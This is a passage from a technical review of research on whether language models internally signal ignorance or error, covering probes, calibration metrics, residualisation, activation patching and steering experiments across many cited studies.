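A small study of Polish models separates familiarity from reliability more directly. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, asked four Bielik models, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters, to identify 42 famous athletes, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 invented ones in one sentence each. Linear probes at the last token of the prompt separated the famous athletes from the obscure real ones with an AUROC of at least 0.998 in every model. Both groups were real, so the probes can't have relied on the oddness of made-up names.

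The models were far less reliable than one might infer from this score. Under strict grading, the smallest model answered correctly on all five tries for none of the 42 famous athletes, and the largest did so for 19. The small models usually identified the person correctly but added invented achievements. Strict grading also failed some answers only because they had been cut short. Under a more lenient standard, the smallest model was correct on all five tries for 6 athletes and the largest for 33. The four models together declined to answer only twice in 2,520 responses about athletes of all three kinds.

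When Brzezinka looked for a signal of reliability among the famous athletes alone, the results were erratic. At one grading threshold, the smallest model's probe scored 0.58, below its score with shuffled labels. The largest model's probe reached 0.93, but only nine athletes in that test had unreliable answers. The study shows that a model can have an almost perfect familiarity signal and still answer badly, but 42 athletes are too few to determine whether it also has a signal of reliability.

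### Confident errors that probes can detect

Other researchers have had more success detecting confident errors. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected wrong answers to trivia and science questions that the model repeated, in meaning, in all 15 further samples. These errors were as common in larger models as in smaller ones, or slightly more common, while errors that varied between samples became rarer. Semantic entropy can't detect errors that never vary, and it scored between 0.36 and 0.54. Probes on the last token did much better, scoring 0.75 to 0.86 on the repeated errors and 0.86 to 0.96 on the varying ones in four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters.

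These were errors of recall, so recall alone doesn't prevent detection. But the signal may not reflect the model's own knowledge. Tan and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B's science answers to other models and trained probes on those models' hidden states. On the repeated errors, the probe on a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 0.81, almost as much as the 0.83 from Qwen2.5-7B's own hidden states, and the probe on a 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 0.87. Much of the signal must therefore come from features of the text that different models represent, as when Ji and colleagues predicted Llama 2's failures from Mistral's hidden states.

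In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B about 6,100 FinQA questions. Each question comes with an excerpt from a financial filing and requires a calculation, such as the percentage change in a figure between two years. Wang counted an answer as confident if eight further samples all agreed with it. Between 15% and 23% of the confident answers were wrong.

| Method, on confident FinQA answers | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
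|---|---|---|---|
| Best single output measure | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Trained combination of four output measures | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Probe before the answer begins | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Probe averaged over the whole answer | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.76 |

The output measures were three scores based on token probabilities and the model's own true-or-false verdict on its answer. The probe beat them even before the model had written anything, which is evidence that the model has a signal it doesn't express when it makes errors that look certain from its output.

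The signal is weaker than it appears in the table, because a probe can score above 0.5 from surface features of the text alone. In a pilot with 800 questions, Wang trained a probe on a copy of Qwen3-8B with random parameters, and it scored 0.63. The probes that read the state before the answer scored only 0.07 to 0.10 above that rough baseline. They may also have detected questions that are hard for any model, since Wang didn't compare them with probes on another model's hidden states.

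The result didn't carry over well to TAT-QA, a second set of financial questions. The probes before the answer scored 0.59 to 0.64 on confident answers, close to the score for random parameters. The probes over the whole answer scored higher, at 0.68 to 0.71, but the test included only 44 to 74 confident errors per model. Training a probe on one dataset and testing it on the other lowered its score by 0.07 to 0.16, and the transferred probe usually did worse than the output measures.

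### Calculation and recall

Calculating from a supplied document differs from recall, which could explain some of the disagreement between Wang and Cheang and colleagues. The document contains everything needed for the right answer, so the model may compute all or part of that answer and still write a different one. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025) reports a similar result for three-digit addition. Simple probes could recover both the model's answer and the correct sum from the hidden states, even when the model's answer was wrong, and the paper's error detectors were right more than 90% of the time. If both results are present, a mismatch between them can signal an error. When a model wrongly recalls Chicago as Obama's birthplace, there may be no second result to compare it with.

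Wang's breakdown of errors partly fits this account. The probe over the whole answer beat the combined output measures by the most where the model had the right figures but combined them wrongly, and where it got the sign wrong. The probe scored 0.70 to 0.81 on these errors, against 0.47 to 0.61 for the output measures. Its advantage was smaller where the model used the wrong figures.

Even in reasoning tasks, though, the strength of the signal varies widely between models. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that probes detected errors in written reasoning with an AUROC of about 0.95 in a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, 0.67 in one with 7 billion, and 0.98 in one with 72 billion.

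A conflict between two results is a less natural explanation for the probes that worked before Wang's models had started their step-by-step calculations, and it can't explain why Tan and colleagues could detect repeated errors of recall. How researchers select "confident" errors probably matters too. A model might name John as the father of every obscure Englishman. That answer would recur in every sample, so Tan and colleagues would count it as a repeated error. But the answer hardly depends on which person the question is about, so Cheang and colleagues would put it in the unassociated group, where probes work well.

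The models also differed in training. Cheang and colleagues probed models trained only to predict text, while Wang's were also trained to follow instructions. To find out how much the task itself matters, researchers would need to test the same model on recall questions and calculations, with one definition of confidence and the same baselines.

### How a model could come to represent truth

Probes can often separate true statements from false ones, which suggests that a model could check its own answers. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) describes one way a model can come to encode this distinction, but that encoding would not help with the Chicago example.

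They trained a one-layer model on sequences of two statements, each linking a subject to an attribute. In a share ρ of the sequences both attributes were correct, and in the rest both were random. A model that detects a false first statement can assign a lower probability to the correct attribute in the second. With many possible attributes, this reduces its average prediction loss by the entropy of ρ, which is 1 bit if half the sequences are true and 0.08 bits if 99% are. At 99%, the model memorised the facts within 1,000 batches, but a probe could separate true from false sequences only after about 7,500. In between, the model could recall the facts without marking false statements as false.

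The encoding comes from comparing the attribute that the model recalls with the one in the text. In simplified form, the model adds a vector *u* for the recalled attribute and subtracts the vector for the stated one:

*d* = β(*u*<sub>recalled</sub> − *u*<sub>stated</sub>)

If the two attributes match, their vectors cancel and *d* is zero. If they differ and their vectors are perpendicular unit vectors, the squared length of *d* is 2β². A later step that rescales the hidden state turns this difference in length into one that a linear probe can read.

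In this setting, "true" means the attribute that appears most often with the subject in training. Suppose a model recalls Chicago as Obama's birthplace and then writes Chicago. The recalled and stated attributes cancel, so the encoding marks Chicago as true, and it would mark Honolulu as false. The model could mark Chicago as false only if it had another way to retrieve the right answer, such as a strong link from Honolulu back to Obama. The encoding could also mark an answer as false if it differs from what the model recalls, as can happen when the program samples a less probable token.

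Large models may do something more complicated. Ravfogel and colleagues examined training checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B. Between steps 3,000 and 20,000, the share of facts the model completed correctly rose from 24% to 66%, and the AUROC of a probe for whether the preceding statements were true rose from 0.59 to 0.75. By the end of training, they were 88% and 0.83. The encoding of truth thus grew while the model was still memorising facts, and the researchers found no evidence that rescaling produced it. They present their mechanism as one of several possibilities.

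Results from conversations also suggest that a "truth" probe may follow the model's own answer. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes a truthfulness probe that was fitted to Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states at its first answer, then left unchanged as the user replied. In later turns, the probe's reading moved with the answer the model kept.

### What would show more than recall

Probes may therefore be detecting recall or familiarity. Such a signal can still be useful, since it would flag the question about Vaalund as risky and it accounts for most of the errors that Cheang and colleagues studied. But it would treat Obama's birthplace as safe, much as a known-entity feature would misfire on his name.

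*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) proposes checking whether a probe's score rises steadily with the logarithm of a name's popularity, as it should if the score reflects how often the name appeared in training. A signal of truth would still have to distinguish correct answers from errors when popularity and recall are held equal. To test for one, researchers could pair each confident error with a correct answer to the same type of question about an equally famous person. The paired answers should have similar probabilities and show a similar shift when attention to the name is blocked. Researchers could then train probes at every layer on questions about parents and test them on questions about spouses and birth dates. Recall or familiarity could not easily explain an AUROC of 0.75 if a text-only classifier and a probe on another model both scored well below that.

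Researchers could control the facts more tightly by training a model on biographies of invented people. Twenty sentences would state each person's birthplace. For half the people, other details, such as where their parents lived and where they were baptised, would fit the stated birthplace. For the other half, those details would point to a different town, which the researchers would treat as the true birthplace. The model should recall the stated birthplace equally well for both groups. If a probe could tell the groups apart for new people, before the model answered, the hidden states would carry a signal that the recalled answer conflicts with other things the model has learned. But if every sentence in the training data agreed on the wrong town, the model would have no basis for distinguishing the error from a fact, and the missing-signal hypothesis would hold for that error.

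## Measuring how much of the signal reaches the output

When a probe finds a signal of ignorance in the hidden states, the output may reflect all of it, part of it or none. To measure this, researchers record three measures for each answer: a probe's estimate of whether the answer is right, the probability the model gave the answer's tokens, and the confidence the model states when asked.

Suppose a model answers that Henrik Vaalund was born in 1843 and states that it is 85% confident. The model gave that year a probability of only 9%, and the probe gives a 10% chance that the answer is right. Taken alone, the stated 85% suggests that the signal was lost between the probabilities and the words. But if the model states 99% for Darwin's birth year and for everything else it gets right, 85% is a sign of doubt, although few readers would recognise it as one.

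The three readings should come from the same point in a conversation. *Not One Belief* measured several kinds of confidence in Qwen2.5-7B before and after a user's follow-up message. The message improved the calibration of stated confidence, worsened the calibration of token probabilities, and did not change the probability of "true" when the model judged its own answer. A researcher who took one reading before the message and another after it could mistake the message's effect for a loss of signal.

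Token probabilities can also be low just because the probability is split among several wordings of the same answer. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because the answer is a single letter or digit.

### Ranking loss and scale loss

If some of the signal doesn't reach the output, the output separates right answers from wrong ones less well than the hidden state does. This is *ranking loss*, and it gives the output a lower AUROC. In *scale loss*, the output ranks answers as well as the hidden state does, but its confidence scores don't match how often the model is right.

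The usual measure of scale is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). Researchers group answers by confidence and compare the average confidence in each group with the share of right answers. If group *b* contains *n<sub>b</sub>* of the *N* answers, then

ECE = Σ (*n<sub>b</sub>*/*N*) × |share right in *b* − average confidence in *b*|

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, half of them right. It states 95% confidence in every right answer and 90% in every wrong one. Its AUROC is 1 because its confidence is higher for every right answer than for any wrong one. But it is badly overconfident, with an ECE of 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.475. The table compares this model with two others that are also right half the time.

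| Stated when right | Stated when wrong | AUROC | ECE | Best corrected figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 1 | 0.475 | 100% and 0% |
| 95% | 95% | 0.5 | 0.45 | 50% for every answer |
| 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 0 | 50% for every answer |

The first two models have almost the same ECE, but only the first one's confidence figures help find errors. Anyone with a record of its past answers could learn that 95% means right and 90% means wrong, a correction called *recalibration*. Recalibrating the second model would give every answer 50%, which doesn't help find errors. The third model has a perfect ECE but is no better than the second at flagging its errors.

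Scale loss therefore doesn't reduce the usable information in the model's words for a reader who can learn what each number means. Only ranking loss supports the unexpressed-signal hypothesis as defined earlier. But scale loss can be as misleading as ranking loss for someone who asks a single question and sees "90%".

### Good calibration without a useful signal

A signal can have a low ECE even if it doesn't rank correct answers above wrong ones. This happened in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026), which tested two small open models that answer questions about images. The test used 100 photographs of food, each with four possible names. Each photograph appeared in a clean version and in 18 versions with defects such as blur, compression or darkness.

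One model, Qwen2-VL-2B, stated an average confidence of 87% to 90% in every version. It was right about 99% of the time on clean photographs, so its ECE there was low. But its stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.49, compared with 0.92 for the average probability of its answer tokens. The other model, SmolVLM, gave a readable confidence figure in only one of five trial attempts.

Ferdous then used clean photographs to recalibrate Qwen2-VL's stated confidence. This reduced the ECE on clean photographs from 0.090 to 0.002, in effect by raising stated confidence from about 90% to about 99%. In severe darkness, where the model was right only 22% of the time, the same correction raised the ECE from 0.650 to 0.756. The model's stated confidence had barely changed as its accuracy fell, so no rescaling could make it fit both conditions.

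The AUROC of 0.92 on clean photographs is weak evidence because, at 99% accuracy, there was only one error to rank. Four conditions with 7 to 13 errors are more informative. In these, token probabilities scored 0.91 to 0.96 and stated confidence scored 0.50 to 0.69, although the conditions aren't independent because they used the same photographs. In severe darkness, token probabilities had no advantage, scoring 0.62 against 0.68 for stated confidence. But accuracy there was 22%, close to what guessing among four options would give, and no confidence measure can reliably pick out lucky guesses.

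### A forecaster with the right order and the wrong scale

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, found a gap that was mostly a difference in scale. They gave models news articles and asked about events such as where a football match would take place. Their main model was Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained further in forecasting. It reasoned in writing, then gave an answer and a probability that the answer was right. The probe read the hidden states for the prompt and the reasoning. The researchers also tested two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air.

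| Model | AUROC, probe | AUROC, stated | ECE, probe | ECE, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.756 | 0.758 | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.768 | 0.669 | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.783 | 0.691 | 0.102 | 0.255 |

Eternis-Forecaster's stated confidence ranked its answers as well as the probe did. That confidence was close to its actual accuracy below 50% and too high above that. When it stated 93%, it was right 70% of the time, and when it stated 75%, it was right 44% of the time. Converting 93% to 70% and 75% to 44% would remove much of the error without access to the hidden states.

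Sarfati and colleagues conclude that the models' internal states contain more information than the models can put into words. The results for Eternis-Forecaster don't support this on questions like those in its training, at least for ranking. But equal AUROCs don't prove that the two readings contain the same information, because each might catch errors the other misses. Combining them is one way to check. When Liu and colleagues averaged GPT-J's output with a probe on science questions, the result was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 88.6% for the probe and 84.1% for the output.

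The AUROC of Eternis-Forecaster's stated confidence fell to 0.587 on questions from Al Jazeera, which differed from the training questions in theme and format. This could be ranking loss, but the signal in the hidden states may also have weakened. Sarfati and colleagues report no AUROC for the probe on these questions. The probe's ECE also rose, to 0.140, compared with 0.178 for stated confidence.

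The two GLM models showed both kinds of loss, but part of the ranking loss may be an artefact, because their written reasoning sometimes contained a draft answer or a probability that the probe could pick up. When the researchers left out such cases, the probe's AUROC for GLM-4.5-Air was still 0.110 higher than that of stated confidence, with an interval of 0.069 to 0.149. For GLM-4.7-Flash, the advantage was 0.055, and the interval included zero. Eternis-Forecaster's extra training may explain why it did better, since training can correct stated confidence.

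Much of the signal may concern the articles rather than gaps in stored knowledge. Eternis-Forecaster was right on 86% to 94% of the questions whose articles mentioned the answer and on 26% to 33% of the others, so a probe or a stated figure could rank answers fairly well by reflecting whether the articles seemed to settle the question.

### Confidence in an answer and willingness to give it

Stated confidence may also measure something other than the chance of being right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested eight models, counting Qwen 3 235B twice, with and without written reasoning. Without reasoning, Qwen 3 235B, Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-4o answered multiple-choice versions of SimpleQA questions and harder science questions from MMLU-Pro.

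Each model first chose an answer. In a separate prompt, it rated how likely the answer was to be correct, both on a scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain" and as a number from 0 to 100. A third prompt asked it whether to show the answer to a user or abstain. The rating prompts did not mention this later choice.

In the four models without reasoning, the probability of the chosen option separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80. The models' verbal confidence ratings scored 0.53 to 0.65, and their numerical ratings scored 0.51 to 0.68. The stated ratings lose some of the ranking information in the output probabilities, and recalibration can't restore it because it doesn't reorder the answers.

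The ratings predicted whether the model would stand by its answer better than they predicted whether the answer was correct, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average across all eight models. For token probabilities in the four models without reasoning, the two AUROCs were almost equal. Every model abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones.

A higher AUROC for the decision doesn't by itself show that stated confidence measures willingness to answer. Suppose a model gives every answer it rates 70 or above and withholds the rest. Its ratings predict its decisions perfectly, even if they are only rough estimates of correctness.

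#### Removing what the two readings share

To separate these explanations, Kumaran used *residualisation*, which removes from one reading whatever another reading can predict. He fitted a straight line that predicts stated confidence from token probability:

stated confidence = *a* + *b* × token probability + *r*

The residual *r* is the stated confidence minus the confidence the line predicts. In an invented example, *a* is 50 and *b* is 0.4, with both readings in per cent. For an answer with a token probability of 60% and a stated confidence of 90%, the line predicts 74%, so the residual is +16. For one with a token probability of 90% and a stated confidence of 80%, the line predicts 86%, so the residual is −6.

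The residuals would predict neither correctness nor the decision if stated confidence were just a noisy copy of the token probability, and would predict both if it contained further evidence about the answer. In the four models without reasoning, the residuals of the verbal ratings predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.77, but their median AUROC for correctness was 0.49, no better than guessing. When Kumaran reversed the procedure and removed from the token probabilities what the verbal ratings could predict, the remainder still predicted correctness with a median AUROC of 0.69.

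The ratings therefore seem to contain something about willingness to answer that is separate from correctness. Kumaran also controlled for the correctness of the answer and the difficulty of the question, and the ratings still predicted whether the model would answer. However, the method removes only linear relationships, and it treats token probability as the best available measure of the evidence for an answer.

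In some cases, the residuals scored below 0.5 for correctness. The subtraction itself can cause this if both readings share a bias unrelated to correctness, such as one towards the first option. It removes the bias by subtracting a share of the token probability, which also removes some information about correctness. A score below 0.5 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the models stated higher confidence when they were wrong.

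#### Models that reason in writing

The ranking loss was less clear in the models that reasoned before answering. In four of the seven comparisons Kumaran could make, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than token probability did. Once the written reasoning has settled on an answer, the next token often has a probability of almost 1, even if that answer is wrong. Kumaran tried to avoid this problem on two of the question sets by measuring the probabilities 95% of the way through the reasoning, but he treats even these probabilities as a partial measure.

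Another option is to read the probabilities before the reasoning starts. Sarfati and colleagues did this by making a 32-billion-parameter version of Eternis-Forecaster answer immediately. They then sorted the questions by how widely the model spread its probability over possible answers. The immediate answer was right about 54% of the time in the third of questions with the least spread, compared with 9% in the third with the most. The output probabilities therefore contained a useful signal before the model had written any reasoning.

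### What orthogonal directions can show

The two readings may disagree because one direction in the hidden state tracks accuracy and an unrelated one determines stated confidence. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) reports evidence for this in three families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

They asked each question 50 times and trained a linear probe to predict the share of right answers from the hidden state at the end of the prompt. They then used a different prompt, which asked only for a confidence rating, and trained a second probe to predict that rating. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probes accounted for up to 55% of the variation in accuracy and 85% of the variation in stated confidence on new questions. The cosine similarity between the two probes' weights stayed below 0.04 at every layer, so their directions were almost orthogonal.

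Two orthogonal probes can give identical readings. Suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers that are always equal on real questions. One probe reads the first number, with weights (1, 0), and the other reads the second, with weights (0, 1). The cosine between the weights is zero, but the two probes give the same score on each question. Orthogonality shows that an experimenter could change one reading without changing the other, but not that the readings differ on real questions.

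Small cosines are also common when vectors have thousands of dimensions. Two random directions in 3,600 dimensions, roughly the size of these hidden states, typically have a cosine about 0.017 above or below zero. Noise in fitting also pushes the cosine towards zero, so two probes for the same property might look unrelated. Researchers could check this by fitting the accuracy probe separately on two halves of the data. If those two probes are also nearly orthogonal, the low cosine between the accuracy and stated-confidence probes is weak evidence that the two properties are unrelated.

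The cosine also depends on how researchers find the directions. Miao and Ungar repeated the comparison using directions computed as differences between average hidden states, such as the average for high-confidence cases minus the average for low-confidence ones. The cosine rose to +0.26 at one layer with the prompt that asked only for a rating, and fell to −0.63 at another layer with the prompt that asked for both a rating and a solution.

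Miao and Ungar attribute this reversal to interference from reasoning, which they call the "reasoning contamination effect". But they told the model to give its rating before the solution, and they took the hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The effect would therefore have to come from preparing to solve the problem or from some other difference between the prompts.

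A single pair of directions may miss shared structure, so Miao and Ungar also extracted ten directions for each property and compared the two sets. The average angle between the sets was 76° to 80°, depending on the layer, compared with about 79° for random sets. This makes it less likely that they overlooked a shared direction, but different directions can still produce related scores.

Kumaran found that, in Gemma 4, a probe for correctness and a probe for the later decision had a cosine similarity of −0.01. The same cautions apply to this result. The study's stronger evidence is that stated confidence and token probability ranked the same answers differently.

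### Giving the output the same labels

A probe is trained on examples labelled right or wrong, while the model's output usually isn't tuned on such labels. Part of any gap between them may therefore come from the probe's training. Liu and colleagues raised this objection in 2023 about probes whose answers had seemed more truthful than the models' own.

Labels help even when the output already ranks every true statement above every false one. Suppose a model gives "true" a probability of 0.8 for every true statement and 0.6 for every false one. If it picks the more probable word, it always answers "true". If half the statements are true, its accuracy is 50%, even though its AUROC is 1. A probe trained on labels would learn where to set the cut-off and could reach 100%. Liu and colleagues attribute much of their probes' advantage to better calibration. They also expected that better prompts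 would have changed the models' answers, especially on the factual claims.

As described earlier, GPT2-XL's outputs overtook the probe on two question sets after fine-tuning, but the probe stayed 1.7 percentage points ahead on a third set. Fine-tuning changes the model, so this comparison doesn't show what the original output contained. A fairer test is to train a classifier on the unmodified model's output.

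1. For each answer, record several output measures: its probability, how widely the model spreads probability over the alternatives, whether repeated samples agree, and the stated confidence.
2. Train a classifier on these measures to predict which answers are right, using the same labelled questions as the probe.
3. Train a probe on the hidden states, and another classifier on the hidden states and output measures together.
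4. Compare the AUROCs on new questions. Recalibrate every reading on the same set of held-back answers before comparing ECE.

If adding the hidden states to the output measures improves the predictions, the improvement shows how much of the signal is missing from the output measures. In the usable information calculation, the baseline *B* then includes both the output measures and the wording of the question. The usual probing controls are still needed, because the probe could learn from the labels which topics are hard.

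To improve calibration, Miao and Ungar used the accuracy probe to set a target confidence for each question, then steered the model's stated confidence towards it. On mathematics problems, this reduced Llama-3.1-8B's ECE from 0.149 to 0.037. They did not compare this method with a simple recalibration of the stated figures using the same labels, which might have achieved much of the improvement.

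Kumaran's tests on Gemma 4 come close to the fair comparison. A probe on the hidden state just after the answer predicted correctness with an AUROC of about 0.66. A classifier trained with the same labels on the token probability and the two confidence ratings did about equally well, so there was no sign that the hidden states held information about correctness beyond what was in the output measures. A probe at the end of the question, before the model had seen the answer options, scored only 0.53. The hidden states did hold extra information about whether the model would later abstain. A probe predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.94, about 0.12 higher than the output measures.

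Results for calculation tasks look different. On financial questions, Wang's probes beat a trained combination of output measures, though less convincingly on a second set of questions. Sarfati and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics, using a probe that read the hidden state just before the final answer. The probe's AUROC was 0.894, compared with 0.752 for the best output measure. In a version of the model trained to state calibrated confidence, the figures were 0.929 and 0.865. After recalibration with labels, this version's stated confidence had a lower ECE than the probe (0.125 against 0.143). But recalibration can't restore a lost ranking of answers by how likely they are to be correct, so the probe's higher AUROC is still evidence of a signal missing from the individual output measures. A classifier trained on all of those measures together might have closed some of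 the gap.

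## Changing the signal to see whether the model uses it

A probe can find a signal that the model doesn't use when deciding whether to answer. Suppose the early layers compute how common a name such as Henrik Vaalund is, because that helps to predict what kind of text will follow. A probe could use this quantity to predict which questions about people the model gets wrong. But the later layers might not use it when the model chooses between "1843" and "I don't know".

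Adding the signal tests whether it is enough to change the model's behaviour, and removing it tests whether the behaviour depends on it. Adding the signal can have an effect even when removing it has none, because the model may hold the same information in two places and still have the second copy after the first is removed.

### Restoring a damaged signal

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that found some signals the model used and others it did not. The researchers showed Gemma 3 27B its own answers to TriviaQA questions and asked whether each was correct. The model said yes to 98% of the right answers, but also to 68% of the wrong ones.

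The researchers summarised such results with *d′* ("d-prime"), a measure from psychology:

*d′* = *z*(share of right answers accepted) − *z*(share of wrong answers accepted)

The function *z* converts a percentage into standard deviations from the mean of a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 98% becomes 2.05. A model that accepts right and wrong answers equally often has a *d′* of 0, whatever that rate is. The rounded percentages above give 2.05 − 0.47, or about 1.6, close to the paper's 1.67.

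They then used patching on 1,000 questions.

1. In a clean run, give the model the normal prompt and save its hidden states.
2. In a corrupted run, replace the input vectors of the answer's tokens with averages, so that the model can't tell which answer it is judging.
3. Repeat the corrupted run, but copy in one saved hidden state from the clean run, at one layer and one position.
4. Check how much of the model's ability to judge its answers comes back.

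Corruption lowered *d′* from 1.17 to 0.09. The table shows the best result from restoring each position.

| Position restored | Layer with the best result | *d′* |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the answer | 15 | 1.23 |
| Line break just after the answer | 30 | 0.89 |
| One position after the line break | None | No recovery |
| Nine positions after the line break | None | No recovery |
| Last token of the prompt | 35 | 1.25 |

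Restoring the hidden state at the line break alone recovered 0.80 of the lost 1.08, or 74%. Probes could also predict the model's verdict from the hidden states at the two later positions, but restoring those states had no effect, so the model did not use the signal there.

When Kumaran and colleagues replaced the hidden state at the line break with its average, *d′* changed by at most 0.062. But at layer 27, removing the last answer token left a *d′* of 0.82, and removing both positions left 0.31. The line break seems to hold a second copy of the signal, which matters only when the first is damaged. The small change from removing the line break alone therefore doesn't show that the model never uses the signal there.

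The hidden state at the line break might contain the answer itself rather than an evaluation of it, and later layers could then evaluate the answer. The researchers argue that the evaluation is easier to isolate at this position than at the answer's own tokens. Copying the whole hidden state can't confirm that, because it copies everything the state contains. One could test it by moving the state between questions. If the state that follows a wrong answer about one person makes the model reject a right answer about another, the state contains an evaluation.

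The experiment supports the unexpressed-signal hypothesis for about a third of Gemma's wrong answers, those it rejected when asked to check them. The smaller Qwen 2.5 7B gave similar results. But both models were checking finished answers, so the signal may not have existed before they answered.

### How to steer

Patching can only copy in states that the model has produced on some other run. Steering adds a chosen vector of any size:

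*h′* = *h* + *a*‖*h*‖*w*

Here *h* is the original hidden state, ‖*h*‖ is its length, *w* is a direction scaled to length 1, and *a* sets the strength. If the hidden state has length 40 and *a* is 0.1, the added vector has length 4. The experimenter computes *w* from one set of questions and tests it on another.

#### Choosing the direction

The probe's own weights may be a poor choice for *w*, because the best direction for reading a signal may not be a good one for changing it. Suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers, where the first is the signal plus some noise and the second is the same noise alone. The best probe subtracts the second from the first to cancel the noise, so its weights are (1, −1). But questions with and without the signal differ on average only in the first number, so the difference between their averages points along (1, 0).

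If later layers use only the first number, adding a vector of length 1 changes that number by 1 when the vector points along the mean difference, but by only 0.71 when it points along the probe's direction. If later layers use the first number minus the second, the probe's direction has the larger effect, changing the result by 1.41 rather than 1. Only an experiment can show which the layers use.

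Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a whole range of directions between these two in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. Up to scaling, each direction has the form

*w<sub>λ</sub>* = (Σ + λ*I*)<sup>−1</sup>(μ<sub>1</sub> − μ<sub>0</sub>)

where μ<sub>1</sub> and μ<sub>0</sub> are the average hidden states with and without the concept, Σ is a matrix that records how the numbers in the hidden state vary together within each group, and *I* is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction like a probe's, and a very large λ gives the mean difference.

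In tests of two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment, the direction that best detected the concept was not the one that best changed it in any of the six combinations of model and concept. For truthfulness, the best detectors had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.97, but directions close to them shifted the model's preference for true answers only 21–64% as much as the mean difference did.

For sentiment, steering along the best detectors worked about as well as steering along the mean difference, and steering along directions between the two worked 27–56% better. That gain disappeared in two of the three models when the researchers used the same texts for detecting and steering. The safest conclusion is that a weak effect from steering along a probe's weights doesn't show that the signal is unused.

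#### Limiting the side effects

A strong enough push in any direction will change a model's answers, so a comparison between directions needs a fixed limit on the damage. Sadeghi and Becker measured how much steering changed the model's predictions after 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia. If *p* is the next-token distribution without steering and *q* the distribution with it, the side effect is the average over those sentences of

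*KL*(*p*, *q*) = Σ *p<sub>i</sub>* ln(*p<sub>i</sub>*/*q<sub>i</sub>*)

If there are only two possible tokens and steering changes their probabilities from 0.90 and 0.10 to 0.88 and 0.12, the KL divergence is about 0.002 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The limit for steering towards "unknown" was between 0.0012 and 0.0018 nats, so the steering was gentle. When steering is weak, the divergence grows with the square of the strength *a*, so doubling *a* roughly quadruples it.

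Even with this limit, two directions that disturb encyclopaedia sentences equally may disturb a quiz question by different amounts. The experimenter therefore also steers along random directions, scaled to disturb the encyclopaedia sentences by the same amount. If these produce just as many refusals, the refusals came from the disturbance, not the chosen direction. Several random directions are better than one, since any single one may be unusual.

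### What an "I don't know" means

Suppose steering makes the model answer "I don't know" to the question about Vaalund. The added vector may have strengthened a representation of ignorance that the model then used, or it may have made the words "I don't know" more probable without changing any such representation. The second explanation is especially plausible when the vector comes from comparing questions the model declines with questions it answers, because the two groups differ in what the model is about to write.

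Even if steering mostly affects questions the model can't answer, it may still be a direct push towards refusing. For example, the vector might add 2 to the log-odds of declining (the logarithm of the chance of declining divided by the chance of answering) on every question. That would raise a 27% chance of declining to 73%, but a 1% chance to only 7%.

The experimenter adds the same vector on every question, so any difference in the response comes from the model's own state. If steering turns more wrong answers than right ones into refusals, the model was already closer to declining on the questions it got wrong. This is evidence of an ignorance signal whatever the vector represents, unless the wording of the questions explains the difference.

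To test whether the vector represents ignorance or only promotes refusing, the experimenter can measure its effect on other behavior. If it represents ignorance, adding it should also lower the model's stated confidence and make a model with a search tool look things up more often. Neither effect need appear if the vector only promotes refusing.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando and colleagues found their steering vectors without using refusals, so the vectors are less likely to push the model directly toward refusing. They used *sparse autoencoders*, separate networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Each vector in the dictionary is called a feature, and it is active if it contributes to the sum. The autoencoders were trained on the base version of Gemma 2, which had not been trained to answer or decline questions.

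They scored each feature as the share of known entities on which it was active minus the share of unknown ones. They did this separately for players, films, cities and songs, and chose the feature whose lowest score of the four was highest. A feature that scored 0.5 on every type would beat one that scored 0.9 on players and 0.1 on songs. They chose a feature for unknown entities in the same way, with the subtraction reversed.

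Researchers steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B on 100 questions about unknown entities, with ten randomly chosen features as a control. Adding the unknown-entity feature produced refusals almost every time. In one example, it made the model decline a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the known-entity feature reduced refusals slightly, and in one case led the model to invent details about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown.

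Ferrando and colleagues also altered the model's parameters so that no layer could write along the unknown-entity direction, and refusals fell sharply. The chat model's refusals therefore seem to depend on a signal that already existed in the base model, which supports the view that later training connected that signal to the words "I don't know".

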